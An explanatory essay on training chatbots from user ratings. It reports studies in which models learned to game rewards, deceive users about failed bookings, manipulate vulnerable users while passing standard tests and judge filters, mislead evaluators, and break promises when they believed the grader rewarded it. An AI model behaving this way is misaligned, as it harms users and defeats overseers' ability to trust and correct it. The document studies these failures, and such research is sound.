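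Meta also had plenty of user feedback, and the team trained models to predict five signals: whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or write a comment. Continuation and thumbs-up were the most reliable signals, and the models' predictions of them largely agreed with the annotators' preferences. But the team judged user signals unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning because of four biases.

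| Bias | What Meta observed | Likely result of training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Users skip early clarifying questions and rate the final answer | Long answers in place of questions |
| Ending bias | Thumbs-up come at the end, among thanks and good nights | Flattery and early goodbyes |
| Uneven ratios across uses | Some uses, such as romantic role-play, have a very different share of positive signals from others, such as making images | Scores that depend on the use, not the reply |
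| Confounding by earlier turns | Predictions depend too much on the user's mood in earlier turns | Credit for replies that did nothing to earn it |

A reward model that scores conversations only by topic does little harm in a single round of training, but it might do more over many rounds. If the chatbot drifts towards romance, it may attract more users who want romance, and their conversations will then make up more of the next training set.

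The team therefore used continuation and thumbs-up only as extra scores in the third step of the cycle, to help rank replies for the model to imitate. Ranking is not safe in itself, because Han and colleagues also trained by picking the best of several replies, and their chatbot learned to say goodbye at the wrong moment. Meta's main protection was probably that it gave annotators' preferences more weight than users' signals.

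### What the engagement figures measure

Meta's stated goal was engagement, and the annotators also picked the more engaging reply. A chatbot can raise engagement without becoming more helpful. For example, a user who has to rephrase a request three times sends more messages than one who gets an answer straight away. In social chat, wanting to continue is closer to the purpose of the product, but someone who stays up late talking to a character may still regret it the next day. A seven-day test is too short to show whether they will feel the same way in a month.

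Some of the gains came from a new feature rather than better conversation. Version 9's entire gain, a 1.7% increase in breadth over a text-only version in an A/B test, came from adding image generation.

Some other measures improved and others got worse. The share of replies that an AI judge found to break a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, which helps the users who wrote those instructions. But version 7 solved only 50.5% of problems on MATH, a mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the standard Llama model of the same size. On MBPP, a programming test, it scored 66.6% against 86.0%. Few people ask a role-play character to write code, but such losses would be unacceptable in a general assistant.

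### Cursor's five-hour cycle

After the launch, Meta's versions came out 19 to 41 days apart. Cursor has cut the cycle for its coding model, Composer, to about five hours. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model and converts users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model's weights, tests the new model and releases it if nothing has got noticeably worse. Besides speeding up improvement, the short cycle means that nearly all the training data come from the model being trained, which makes the noisy signal easier to learn from and over-optimisation less likely.

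In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's code stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The faster responses could account for some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups.

Both signals are implicit feedback, and they are harder to earn by charming the user than a thumbs-up is. Composer still learned to exploit them. The first exploit involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Suppose success earned 1 and failure −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a genuine attempt would earn −0.4 on average, while an invalid call would bring no penalty. Training discouraged genuine attempts at hard tasks but not invalid calls, so the model learned to make invalid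 calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

Composer's second hack was to ask needless clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written. A good assistant should ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking worse than editing, and the share of replies with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Meta's thumbs data, by contrast, was biased against clarifying questions, so how often a model asks them can depend on how its developer scores a turn without an answer.

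### Whether real users make hacks easier to catch

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, but argue that it also makes hacks harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to do and will object, so every hack becomes "a bug report".

In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, says that models can sometimes detect a simulated environment and try tricks that work there. Training on live users removes that opportunity. Programmers are also demanding judges because they can run the code and see it fail.

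Cursor's own examples support the argument less well than one might expect. Cursor discovered the fall in edits through monitoring, and charting how often a model makes edits would work in a simulation too. Developers also catch cheating in simulations. Pulse 2.0's *Cursor* reports that the company found reward hacks in the synthetic tasks for a later model, Composer 2.5. The claim that a higher reward means a better model also depends, as Jackson and colleagues say, on the reward capturing what users want. A reward that did capture this could not be hacked in the first place.

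Real users did not prevent similar problems at OpenAI. When the company withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reported. Users helped expose the flattery by complaining publicly after the release, but the feedback OpenAI had trained on had favored it. In the goblin case, users complained about an overfamiliar tone in November, but OpenAI did not retire the Nerdy personality until March, when GPT-5.5 was already in training.

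How well repeated retraining works depends largely on how soon users can notice a failure. A programmer knows within seconds when a tool call breaks, but a customer whose question a shop's assistant wrongly answers "yes" may not find out for two weeks. If the shop retrained the assistant every five hours, it could have updated it 67 times by then, each time on data that included more satisfied customers.

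### Hostile and careless raters

Some users rate insincerely, and when a system is retrained repeatedly, their votes can influence many later versions. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) measured the damage on a simpler task, in which people label messages as safe or unsafe. A classifier trained only on honest raters' labels was wrong 4% of the time. The error rate rose to 31% when half the raters were trolls who gave false labels, and removing the trolls' data brought it down to 8%. Careless raters who label at random do less harm, because about half of their labels are right by chance.

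A large user base isn't enough to protect a model from one user's influence. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single ordinary user's votes can change a shared model's answers to everyone, including its statements of fact.

Meta dealt with real trolls when it retrained BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot it had opened to the American public in 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) classed about 26% of 227,637 conversations as adversarial, meaning that a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of their messages. Thumbs-up ratings were mostly reliable even in these conversations, where crowdworkers judged 81% of the replies with a thumbs-up to be good, compared with 92% in ordinary ones. Thumbs-down ratings were less reliable, and crowdworkers judged 53% of the replies that users had marked as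 nonsensical to be good.

To remove unreliable raters, the team trained a model on part of the ratings and used it to predict the rest. If too many of a user's ratings disagreed with the predictions, the team dropped that user's feedback. This raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on about a quarter as many labels from crowdworkers gave 88.8%, and combining the two sources gave 89.2%.

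The team retrained the chatbot three times, using a reward model trained on both sources and on safety data. The share of replies that crowdworkers judged good rose from 85.3% to 88.7%, 90.9% and then 94.4%. Repeated training can therefore keep improving a model when the reward is based partly on independent judgments. However, the team also intervened after the first round, adding rules to catch poor replies that the reward model was missing, such as ones with repeated phrases.

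This kind of filter removes people who disagree with the majority, even when they are right. In the shop's data, nearly everyone who rates the assistant's incorrect "yes" gives it a thumbs-up. A customer who knows the refund rules and gives it a thumbs-down would therefore look like a troll, and the shop would discard some of the few ratings that could have corrected its assistant.

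## Manipulation and deception learned from user ratings

When the shop's assistant wrongly says yes, it gets good ratings because customers were already hoping for that answer. An assistant can also get good ratings by changing what a customer believes or does. Suppose it tries to file a valid refund claim and the shop's system returns an error. If it reports the error, the customer will be annoyed. If it says the claim went through, the customer, who can't see the system, will probably give it a thumbs-up. It could also prevent the error from coming up at all by talking the customer out of claiming.

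Training on ratings does not distinguish these routes from good service, and the model can learn them without planning to deceive anyone. If it happens to sample a few misleading replies and users rate them highly, training makes such replies more common. Williams and colleagues, whose simulations used KTO, argue that any system trained to maximise approval gains from influencing the people who give it. Users can be influenced because their moods and beliefs can shift.

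### Four simulated services

To test whether a model would learn manipulation and deception from user ratings, Williams and colleagues built four simulated services. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write about 130,000 opening situations and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe.

| Setting | What the user brings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
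| Therapy talk | A problem such as gambling, smoking or theft, and a strong urge to carry on | Encourage the behaviour and leave out its consequences |
| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, which the booking tool always fails to complete | Claim success, discourage the booking, or ask for more details without mentioning the failure |
| Advice on a risky act | Doubts about trying something for the first time, such as smoking or gambling | Play down the risks, so that more users go ahead |
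| Politics | A question that reveals the user's views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Each round of training had four steps.

1. The model held conversations of one or two turns with simulated users, always from new opening situations.
2. Another language model took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10. This was an untrained copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in three settings and GPT-4o-mini in the setting on risky acts.
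3. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The team discarded the rest.
4. KTO updated the model on these labels.

The team repeated this until the ratings stopped rising, then examined the highest-rated version, since a developer would probably release that one.

Before training, the model behaved well except for some poor advice on risky acts and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of selling the pharmacy's medicines to buy tickets. The trained model called this a "temporary loan" and praised the pharmacist for being proactive.

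KTO can reinforce only what the model writes, and the original model almost never wrote anything like that, so the speed of the change surprised the researchers. The change probably happened in small steps. Slightly more indulgent replies got slightly better ratings, and the next round of training started from a slightly more indulgent model.

### How a model learns to target 2% of users

In these first experiments, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could earn a good rating from them. That is plausible for bookings, where nobody can see the error, but much less so for therapy, where many people would value being told to stop harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. They instructed the rating model that gameable users wanted encouragement and that the others wanted the chatbot to talk them out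 of the behavior.

Even when only 2% of users gave ratings that could be gamed, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening when the share of such users was smaller.

A little algebra shows why training favours this. Suppose that encouragement raises a gameable user's expected rating by $a$ and lowers anyone else's by $b$. If the conversation so far implies a probability $p$ that the user is gameable, encouragement raises the expected rating when

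$$p\,a > (1-p)\,b, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

With $a = b$, the threshold is one half. A model that can't tell users apart has $p = 0.02$ for everyone, so it earns the most reward by giving everyone good advice. A model that can tell them apart earns more by encouraging the 2%. The model therefore learns from the other 98% of ratings whom not to encourage, and those ratings don't protect the 2%.

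The cues in the main experiment were easy to read. Each conversation began with notes about the user, as if from the chatbot's memory of earlier chats. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Further experiments changed the cues.

- When the only difference was that gameable users' notes mentioned red objects and other users' notes mentioned blue ones, the model learned to target the first group even faster. The team suspects that the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more careful.
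- When there were no notes and the opening messages differed only subtly, the model struggled in one-turn conversations but had no trouble with two turns.
- When the openings were identical, the model had to work out the user's type from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

The experiment with colours shows that the model needs no understanding of vulnerability. Any feature that goes along with generous ratings will do. But in these further tests half of the users were gameable, which makes targeting much easier. Suppose a cue appears in 90% of gameable users and 5% of others. If half of all users are gameable, someone who shows the cue is gameable with a probability of 95%. If only 2% are, the probability is

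$$\frac{0.02\times 0.90}{0.02\times 0.90 + 0.98\times 0.05} \approx 27\%,$$

which is below the threshold of one half. The result for 2% of users therefore depends on cues as clear as those in the notes. A chatbot that remembers months of conversations might have them, while a shop's assistant that meets each customer once probably would not.

Random samples and average ratings can easily miss this kind of harm. If the model mistreats all of the 2% and nobody else, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones, and a reviewer who sees one or two will probably mistake them for ordinary errors. If the ratings from those users rise from 3 to 9 out of 10, the overall average rises by 0.12, which looks like a small improvement. To find the problem, a developer would have to know what these users had in common and then examine them separately.

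### Adding safety data and filtering conversations

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they did not reduce it much. They came from other kinds of conversation, so the model could learn from them and still learn to indulge gameable users.

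The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before each KTO update. The team tried four versions: a short general instruction, a long list of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff, and one that added the rejected conversations to the negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version eliminated it and none was consistently the best.

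In therapy talk and politics, using a judge to filter harmful conversations out of the training data did not stop the model from learning to produce them. The judge recognised most of the harmful conversations, and those it let through were much milder than the model's average output. But among the conversations that passed, the more indulgent ones presumably still got better ratings, so training kept rewarding indulgence. In these two settings, the judge would have been more useful for blocking replies before they reached users.

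In the other two settings, the judge missed the subtler tactics. Filtering stopped the booking model from lying about its success, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip. The judge missed this even though it could see the failed tool calls and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

A gate that counts hearts only when a reply passes a helpfulness threshold could fail in the same two ways.

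### Why standard tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues also gave their trained models two public tests for sycophancy and one for toxicity. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one. The other checks whether its comments on a poem, an argument or a proof become kinder when the user claims to like the work. The toxicity test measures how often the model completes sentences with offensive text.

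Even the models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same on the tests as before training. With 2% gameable users, the scores matched those of the original model. Adding safety data improved the therapy model's test scores, but the model remained harmful in therapy conversations, so a developer who relied on the tests would have wrongly concluded that the safety data had worked.

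The tests missed the behaviour because they contain few situations that trigger it. But it also appeared outside the kind of conversations used in training. A model trained to give advice on risky acts also lied about bookings when the team tested it on booking conversations.

Newer tests measure manipulation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for instance, reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and, separately, how much people's beliefs and decisions change. Such a test could still miss a model that manipulates only a small group of users, unless some participants belong to that group or the model mistakes them for members.

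### Distorted reasoning in the scratchpad

Williams and colleagues tested how a therapy model trained with 10% gameable users would justify its advice. They gave it a scratchpad where it could write out its reasoning before replying, and showed it the same person twice, once with notes describing the person as dependent and once as independent.

With the independent version, the model used its scratchpad to describe the dangers of the user's addiction and plan a careful reply. With the dependent version, it argued there that the user needed the drug to keep a job. When its reasoning was harmful, the model almost always appealed to the user's own good. In one extreme test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if they took a particular drug. Only one of 20 replies advised against it. In one scratchpad, the model wrote, "The doctors are wrong, and I am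 right." Yet when the team asked whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, the model answered that it never was.

The researchers call this motivated reasoning, after people's habit of finding arguments for conclusions they already favour. They did not use a scratchpad in training, so the ratings never rewarded the excuses directly, but training on the replies alone still distorted the reasoning.

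In a few cases the scratchpad openly described exploiting the user, but this is weak evidence that the model had such a goal. The team instructed the model to keep asking itself why it wanted each thing until it reached "the root" of its motivation, because its reasoning was otherwise too vague to study. A model pressed in this way may invent a motive. Written reasoning also does not always reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

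Later work reproduced the distortion in simpler tasks. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used KTO to train the same Llama model to make a particular choice, such as taking a smaller payoff now over a larger one later, and then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model broke the principles more often and wrote more strained arguments that it was following them. Some of these arguments led a small monitoring model to miss violations it had caught when it saw only the final answers. They misled a stronger monitor in at most two of about 60 cases.

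### Whether the simulation was rigged

A sceptic could say that the simulated users made the outcome inevitable. The rating model's instructions described what each user wanted to hear, and in the booking setting they included the sentence "The user doesn't like errors." The booking assistant's instructions stated that users would not know about an error unless the assistant told them. In the setting on risky acts, users who went ahead had a good experience and could rate the chatbot more highly as a result. Williams and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic.

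They reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it would be. If a model can learn to target 2% of users, only a small minority has to rate this way. They consider it plausible that some people do, whether because they like validation, judge too early, can't see everything the model does or want to encourage bad behaviour.

This reply is convincing for therapy conversations. Real Claude.ai users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that might distort their beliefs or decisions, so users do give the kind of ratings the simulation assumed. The reply is weaker for bookings, because a traveller without a ticket will soon find out, and a rating collected after the trip would reflect the lie. The instructions also make it hard to tell how much of the booking model's silence came from the ratings alone.

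The choice of KTO matters less, since an earlier version of the experiment that imitated only the best-rated conversations gave similar results, though more slowly. The researchers expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. Their attempts to train on conversations of up to ten turns were unstable and produced no more harm than training on one or two turns, so manipulation over longer conversations remains a prediction.

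The most obvious gap is the lack of real users. The team judged that repeatedly releasing such models to the public would be expensive and possibly unethical, and instead cited a study from the same year in which trained models misled real people.

### Annotators misled by trained models

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to check it. The team used two different reward models to train for the first task. For the second, they rewarded programs that passed two easy tests, since people checking code tend to try only a few simple cases.

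| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. The story model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When the researchers instead rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

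These results now look less reliable. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* reports what Chandna, Fluri and Carroll consider major bugs in the code. During training, the program cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became impossible to answer, and the reward model did not see the story at all. The trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

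Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward model with full stories, a newer Llama model and room for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they truncated the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the tests with people or retrain the programming model, for which the code had truncated about a third of the problems. Wen's team told them it had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't read everything either.

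The criticism weakens the study as evidence about well-run annotation, where a model usually gets more reward for being right, but it applies less to user ratings. A reward model that can't see the story is like a customer who doesn't know the refund rules, because both can judge an answer only by whether it sounds right. The comparison is imperfect, since the shop's assistant can look up the rules and the story model often had nothing to look up.

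Carroll, who helped find the study's faults, was also a lead author of the earlier paper that simulated gameable users and cited the study as support. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that it has already done so in products trained on user feedback. Annotators are also harder to target individually than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply.

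### Larger and newer models

Williams and colleagues repeated their main experiments with three Gemma 2 models from Google, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and problematic behaviour again rose significantly. All these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two 8-billion-parameter models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and trained them on the versions that a simulated audience preferred. Misconduct such as false product claims or disinformation rose in nine of ten combinations of model and measure. The exception was disinformation in one model's posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

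Their study also compared the simulated customers with real people. The simulated customers preferred one trained model's pitches to the original model's 55.9% of the time, and real people preferred them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. Simulated audiences can therefore predict what people will prefer on average, at least for product descriptions. The share of pitches with false claims rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%, too little to explain the extra sales. Most of the gain must have come from more persuasive writing, with the false claims as a side effect.

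The most recent evidence comes from *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 current models in the role of a company's assistant. Each model had a hidden instruction to promote whichever of two options it would not normally recommend. In one case, an airline customer says that money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund every time without the instruction, but with it cited the customer's tight budget as a reason to take the voucher.

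To separate targeting from ordinary salesmanship, the researchers paired each message with one that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." They measured how much more the hidden goal increased exploitation of the original message than of its opposite. Across nine open models, the difference was 10.4 percentage points for customers short of money and 6.7 for anxious ones. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who said they knew a lot. Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money trouble to push the hidden goal. The models generally followed the hidden goal, except GPT-6.1-sol, which promoted the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies.

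The models in this experiment got their goal from an instruction, so none of them learned the behaviour from ratings. The experiment shows that many current models can already use a customer's weakness as a sales argument, so training on ratings would not have to teach that skill, only reward it. GPT-6.1-sol's results show that a model can resist such an instruction, but not whether it would resist many rounds of training that rewarded the same behaviour.

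Ratings might not reveal the problem either. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. People's odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. Automated judges are also of limited use. General-purpose models averaged at most 62% accuracy in distinguishing exploitative sales talk from ordinary sales talk, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained for the purpose reached 79%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data.

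Evidence from deployed products is thinner. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. These cases suggest a link, but nobody has shown that the training caused the replies. According to *When Chatbots Accommodate*, a 2026 audit of companion chatbots, researchers still did not know how these platforms systematically respond to vulnerable users, or how their responses change over weeks of use.

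## What a model's own requests for feedback show about its objectives

A chatbot trained on ratings can learn to earn them by misleading people, or simply by asking for them. But a request like "If I was helpful, please leave me a thumbs-up!" can end up in a shop chatbot's reply in several ways, and most of them reveal little about the model's objectives, even though a customer who sees it at the end of a refund chat may conclude that the chatbot wants to be liked.

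### Where a request comes from

- A prompt added by the interface: the shop's app shows "How did we do?" after every chat, and the model never wrote the words.
- A phrase copied from training text: help pages and support emails often end with "Was this helpful?", so a model that imitates them will too.
- A question needed for the task: "Did the tracking number work?" decides what the assistant should do next.
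- A request designed to gather training data: the developer built the system to ask for corrections and trains on the answers.
- A bid for approval: the request makes a good rating more likely, and the model makes it either to get that rating or because past ratings rewarded it.

The developer can identify an interface prompt by checking which program produced the text. A copied phrase should already appear in the model's output before any training on ratings. The remaining cases are harder to separate, because the model could ask "Did that help?" in any of them.

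### A chatbot built to ask

The clearest example of a system designed to gather training data is the "self-feeding chatbot" that Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built for small talk. It worked like this:

1. After each user message, a classifier predicted how satisfied the user was, from 0 to 1.
2. If the prediction was above 0.5, the conversation went on, and the user's message became an example for the chatbot to imitate.
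3. If it was below 0.5, the chatbot sent a fixed message: "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?"
4. The user's answer became an example for a second task, in which the chatbot learned to predict what feedback it would get at that point. The chatbot then cleared its memory of the conversation and asked for a new topic.
5. From time to time, the researchers retrained the chatbot on everything it had collected.

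The researchers measured how often the chatbot could pick a person's real reply out of 20 candidates. A chatbot trained on 20,000 examples of people talking to each other scored 30.3%, and adding 60,000 examples of each new kind raised this to 39.7%. The gain was smaller when the chatbot started with the full set of 131,000 examples, from 44.7% to 46.3%. About 20,000 corrections helped as much as 60,000 ordinary user messages, even though nearly half of the corrections would not have made sense as replies word for word.

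The timing of the question also mattered. Su and colleagues' telephone system asked for feedback when its estimate of whether a call had succeeded was uncertain. Hancock and colleagues tried asking when the chatbot's choice of what to say next was uncertain, but this identified mistakes poorly, with an F1 of at most 0.56. The classifier reached 0.84 with only 1,000 training examples because its input included the user's reaction, and a reaction such as "What are you talking about?" is a good sign that the previous reply was a mistake.

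Hancock and colleagues' chatbot asks for feedback when a rule in the surrounding program triggers the question, which is always worded the same way. The researchers write that the chatbot asks when it "believes it has made a mistake", but raising the rule's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would have made it ask more often without any change in the part that writes its replies. The requests therefore reveal the researchers' objective, which was to collect corrections. The people answering were paid crowdworkers, so the experiment doesn't show how many ordinary users would answer.

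The paper suggests, as future work, letting a chatbot learn which question brings the most valuable feedback. The chatbot would then choose its own questions, and its choices would depend on how the developer scored the result.

### Asking follows the reward

When models choose their own questions, the reward can lead them to ask more or fewer. Training on heart reactions roughly halved the number of follow-up questions Meta's chatbot asked, while Cursor's Composer asked more because it was not penalized for code it had not written. A general desire for feedback would not explain both changes. These questions were about the user's task, but requests for ratings should respond to reward in the same way.

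Suppose a thumbs-up earns the shop's assistant 1, a thumbs-down −1 and silence 0. Without a request 5% of customers leave a rating, and with one 20% do. If $p$ is the probability that the customer is satisfied, the expected reward is $0.05(2p-1)$ without a request and $0.20(2p-1)$ with one. Asking therefore changes the reward by

$$0.15\,(2p-1),$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above one half. With a customer whose refund has just gone through, for whom $p$ might be 0.9, asking is worth 0.12. With a late customer who has just heard no, for whom $p$ might be 0.3, it costs 0.06. Training on this reward teaches the assistant to ask happy customers and leave the others alone. Hancock and colleagues' system did the reverse, because it was looking for mistakes. If the shop counted only positive reactions, as Meta did with hearts, asking would never cost anything, but it would still pay best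 with happy customers.

This assumes the assistant trains on actual ratings. If it trains on a reward model's predictions, asking for feedback increases its reward only if the reward model has learned that such requests tend to come with good ratings. The reward model can learn this only from logs in which the assistant asked. The habit would therefore probably develop from phrases the assistant had already copied from its training text.

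To ask selectively, the assistant needs no notion of a rating, only the ability to recognise a cheerful customer.

### Questions when the user tries to leave

When a user says goodbye, some companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, prompt the user for another message instead of feedback. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six of these apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. A GPT model played the user. After the companion had replied four times, the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two coders sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. These included implying that the user's leaving would hurt the chatbot, pressing the user with questions, and carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye.

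If a developer trains a companion on how long people stay, replies like these could earn reward, because a user who answers one more question has stayed a little longer. Meta's chatbot, which was trained to earn heart reactions, learned the opposite habit of saying goodbye too early. De Freitas and colleagues studied the apps' replies but not their training, so a companion's clinginess doesn't establish that its developer rewarded engagement. A companion might also beg the user to stay because someone wrote it as a jealous lover, or because lovers in novels talk like that. To identify the cause, a researcher would have to compare the same character before and after training on engagement.

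### Reward as a goal or as a cause

Even if the shop establishes that training on ratings made its assistant ask for them, the training could have produced either a habit of asking or a model that pursues ratings as a goal.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that we should not expect training to produce a model that pursues reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to reward, and those computations need not be about reward. On this view, an assistant that got good ratings after asking for them would learn a tendency to ask, but not necessarily the objective of getting good ratings. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. An assistant like this would choose a thumbs-up it did nothing to earn over helping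 a customer whose rating would be lost.

When coding models began to cheat on tests, many people took this as evidence against Turner's view. Turner replies in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that almost all of the cheating was "specification gaming", in which a model finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as writing the expected answers into a program. A model can do this without caring about the score. Turner also cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged Claude towards editing its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

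Turner gives up one of the original arguments, which was that a model could not come to seek reward because it would not have learned about reward early in training, when its goals form. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen any reasoning about reward that they happen to produce.

Readers of the follow-up raised further objections. One argued that models like o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, seem to "want" to solve the task. By "the task" this reader meant something closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, since it can include tampering with test code. The same reader doubted that o3 would seize control of its reward if it could. Another described a model that was told to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer to show zero. It is hard to say whether that model gamed the specification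 or targeted the measurement itself, and the distinction may not be natural.

Turner's argument also covers only model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE. This restriction does less to rule out reward-seeking than it seems to, because even a simple training method can produce a model that plans ahead, and that model could plan to get reward.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers motives besides high reward on the current task. A model might seek to have each of its actions reinforced, or to be deployed. Developers also use ratings to choose which version of a model to release, so a model that wanted to be deployed would have a reason to ask for good ratings even if it knew that nobody would train on them.

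### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Turner wrote that we don't know how to test reliably why a model took an action, since different motives can produce the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed a partial test. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, whether the grader is a reward model, a test or a monitor. The definition covers models that value approval for its own sake and models that use it to get something else.

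The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed these beliefs by training models on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one experiment, they made two copies of the same model. One learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only by using a restricted tool, which they had promised a supervisor not to use.

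The models were two checkpoints from the training of o3, taken before any safety training. At the early checkpoint, the model broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. At the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. Learning that the grader rewards finishing rather than honesty therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one.

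The documents set the grader against another authority to separate two explanations for a model's behavior. If a model learns only that graders like a certain style of code and then uses it, it may be serving the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. In a 2025 audit at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues had also used documents to give models beliefs about what reward models prefer, and the models then behaved accordingly. That result is suggestive, but without an opposing authority, the models may simply have inferred that users shared those preferences.

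Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three models they had trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. When they applied it to a model trained to cheat on tests, that model moved 86 percentage points towards the grader's preferred coding style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the shorter account, points out that cheating and reward-seeking still don't imply each other. A model can skip difficult tests out of habit, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

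The result may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 during a training course and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The two models differ in many ways, so it is unclear whether o3 is unusual or Olmo 3 had too little of the relevant training.

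It also may not hold for chat. Højmark and colleagues tested programming and similar tasks, where models get a lot of reinforcement learning and can often tell what the grader will check. They suggest that a model might reason about graders on such tasks but rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary conversation. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for reasoning about graders and oversight that went beyond what the scenario mentioned, and confirmed it in about 0.03% of assistant turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

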